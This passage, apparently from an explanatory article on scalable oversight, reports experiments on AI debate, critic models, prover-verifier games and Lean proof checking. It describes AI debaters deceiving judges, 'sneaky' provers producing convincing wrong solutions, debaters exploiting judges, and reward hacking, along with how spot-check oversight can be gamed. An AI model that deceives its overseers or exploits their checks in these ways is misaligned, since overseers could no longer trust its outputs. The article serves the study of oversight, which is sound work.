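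When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy (p = .04). Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer.

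Judges got about 24 of the human debates wrong, and the researchers attributed only two of those errors to rhetoric and style and three to other superficial behaviour. Much more often, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence (46%) or the judge had missed a clear argument (38%). In consultancy, about half the errors occurred because the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

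Judges were also too sure of themselves. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave the right answer at the end and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. Saying "50%" at the start and stopping would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, so there they would have done better by admitting at once that they didn't know.

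Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no advice, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The single adviser and the debate had the same total word limit, so the debate's advantage didn't come from more text. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

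The researchers also made both debaters and single advisers more persuasive by generating several drafts and having a model choose the most convincing one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. Training on ratings may carry the same risk as using a single adviser, because the model learns to win approval without an opponent.

#### Judges who already have a view

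The judges in those experiments had no opinion about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of these judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". The table gives judges' accuracy, with before-and-after figures where the researchers asked the same judges twice.

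| Study | Adviser or debaters | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Single advisers in the COVID-19 study persuaded people of the truth more often than of falsehoods. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 74.7% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer, while judges who started out right stayed right only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Average accuracy still fell slightly because more judges had started out right than wrong.

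Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic in that study. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always saying "50%" would score 0.25.

The 16-point rise in the study by Carro and colleagues probably overstates the benefit. The group that gained 16 points began well below 50% on two-option questions, so its accuracy would have risen even if people had changed their answers at random. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. The reported percentages fit groups of 92, 127 and 105 people, and accuracy across all three rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about ten points is still useful, but judges were still wrong on about four questions in ten.

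Khan and colleagues' judges did far better, probably because their debaters could quote from a text and a tool verified the quotations, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters argued from what the model already knew. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, raters who saw two opposing AI arguments did no better than raters with no help, and may have ignored both arguments.

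Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had read a debate, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

AI judges, which developers might use as overseers instead, gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. But it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

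It is also uncertain how well debate would work as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

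### Having another model point out errors

With a critique, the rater can assess a specific objection instead of searching the whole answer for faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe a program that was meant to open files only in the folder "/safedir" and tested whether a file's location began with those characters. Their critic model, CriticGPT, generated the objection that someone could get round this test by giving another folder a similar name. A rater who hadn't thought of that can still check it by seeing that "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

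To train the critic, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them. The contractors then rated several critiques of the same program. Since they knew about at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique had found it rather than rely on how expert it sounded. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. The assisted reviewers were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, but they reported fewer imaginary bugs.

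The main danger is that the critic reports imaginary bugs, because a convincing one could make a rater reject a correct answer. The researchers could make the critic more thorough only by accepting more of these false alarms, and they didn't know which balance would produce the best ratings.

The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that severely only 6% of the time.

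This suggests that first raters had missed many faults, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 24% appears to come only from answers the critic had already picked out, which were more likely to be bad. No answer key confirmed the faults, so some second raters may have believed a wrong critique. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the improved ratings. They note that critics could introduce consistent biases, which might make training worse.

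### Training models to write checkable solutions

Debates and critiques give the rater more to read. A developer can instead train the first model to write answers that are easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

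The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one that acted as a checker. Each round had two stages:

- The checker learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and earlier rounds.
- The larger model learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the checker. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that convinced the checker.

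The checker was meant to accept correct solutions (*completeness*) and reject every wrong one (*soundness*). The sneaky role, which produces deliberately deceptive solutions, matters because a checker trained only on honest mistakes may learn to reward a tidy layout. Training against deception gives it an incentive to look for the error.

Over several rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training used only an AI checker. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

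The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might be sound except for one phrase mistranslated into an equation. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it shows a clear, step-by-step layout can also make a wrong answer convincing. A developer would need to be sure the model people use always plays the helpful role.

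The method also depends on the checker's size. It worked when the checker's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the main model's. It failed with a checker ten times smaller, and a checker as large as the main model didn't become harder to fool. The training also required an answer key, so the method can't be applied directly to questions without one.

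*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a second learn to translate the solution into a form that is easier to verify. The translation didn't reduce accuracy, but the researchers left measuring how much it helps people to future work.

### Replacing judgement with a test

When a program can run the code or compare an answer with a key, the check doesn't depend on persuading a rater. But the test may cover too little, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Developers can also slip questions with known answers into a rater's work to measure the rater's false positive rate, though this doesn't verify the other answers.

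In mathematics, a test can cover every step of an argument. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its core program, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Until recently, few people wrote proofs this way because it took so much work, but AI has changed that. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a Lean proof of its result on fluid flow at the same time as the ordinary proof.

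OpenAI's work on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is another example. The school method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n grids. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach as the grids get larger, and many researchers expected it to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion operations instead of the school method's trillion.

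OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication runs to 111 pages and comes with a Lean proof that covers part of it, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside check by the group Go Check Yourself. The group rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through two separately written checkers, so a bug in one would be unlikely to hide a mistake. It also looked for hidden assumptions, since Lean accepts any conclusion that follows from the assumptions it is given.

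#### What Lean can't check

A person still has to verify that the formal statement says what its author meant. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes this as the one human step that remains once readers rely on Lean's kernel instead of the model. It is easy to get wrong. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction of natural numbers makes 2 − 3 equal 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses this subtraction could have a valid proof and still not mean what its author intended.

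For matrix multiplication, someone has to read how the Lean file defines the exponent. The definition must cover every possible method, because showing that one family of methods can't beat 9/4 would be a much weaker result. It must also count the right operations and specify which number systems it applies to. A non-expert can run the checker but probably can't judge these definitions. An expert can, and has much less to read than before, because the definitions and final statement are far shorter than the proof.

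A paper's ordinary text may also claim more than its Lean proof covers. On the way to its main result, OpenAI's paper shows that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes a surprisingly large network of a certain kind. Lean had checked this for those networks, but not for the circuits of simple logic gates that computer scientists usually study. Go Check Yourself adds a Lean proof that extends OpenAI's bound to those circuits.

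It also constructed circuits that solve the problem, which shows that such circuits exist. If a faulty definition meant that no circuit could solve it, a statement about "every circuit that solves this problem" would be true but worthless.

Checking a proof also doesn't show why the result matters. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the result about lists settled a question open since the 1970s, but OpenAI didn't notice. Two outside mathematicians pointed it out after reading the paper.

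People may also want an explanation they can follow. After OpenAI published its faster matrix multiplication method in October, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote an account for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). A reader who already trusts the proof can use such an account to learn from the proof, and an error in the account wouldn't undermine the result.

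### When there is no test

No program can tell whether someone should change careers or whether a city should cut bus fares, but developers can still collect a track record for parts of such answers. An analysis of bus fares might predict passenger numbers in a year, and someone can compare the prediction with the count. With enough predictions, a developer could learn whether a model's confident analyses are right more often than its hesitant ones.

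The results usually arrive after the model has been replaced, and they can be ambiguous. If a model advises someone with chest pain to go to hospital and the pain turns out to be harmless, the advice may still have been right. If a city follows a model's advice, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

The other main substitute is to have qualified people thoroughly examine a random sample of answers, as the researchers did when they spent days reviewing two AI-written papers. A small sample can reveal a high error rate, but finding no errors in it doesn't show that the rate is low. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. After 30 checks without an error, e could still be as high as 9.5%, because that rate would produce a clean sample one time in 20.

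Developers could also send reviewers the answers that raters are least sure about. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were at least 75% confident in two thirds of the debates and were right in 94% of those, so reviewers would check the remaining third. But on Carro and colleagues' harder questions, judges who were that confident were right only 74% of the time. Developers therefore also need to send reviewers some answers chosen at random, or reviewers will never see the mistakes that raters are confident about.

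Sampled checks can influence training too, even if they are rare. In the small model of ratings described earlier, raters check a share v of answers and judge the rest by manner. Suppose reviewers do the checking, and a wrong answer that they catch loses c points instead of scoring zero. A correct plain answer then has an expected rating of v, and a wrong expert-sounding one has (1 − v) − vc. The correct answer comes out ahead if

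v(2 + c) > 1.

If reviewers check 30% of answers, a penalty of 1.4 points is enough. If they check 10%, the penalty must exceed 8 points, eight times the reward for a correct answer. The model must also be unable to predict which answers reviewers will check.

With a penalty that large, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a good answer does a lot of damage. This could happen often in research, since two committees in the NeurIPS experiments sometimes reached opposite decisions on the same paper.
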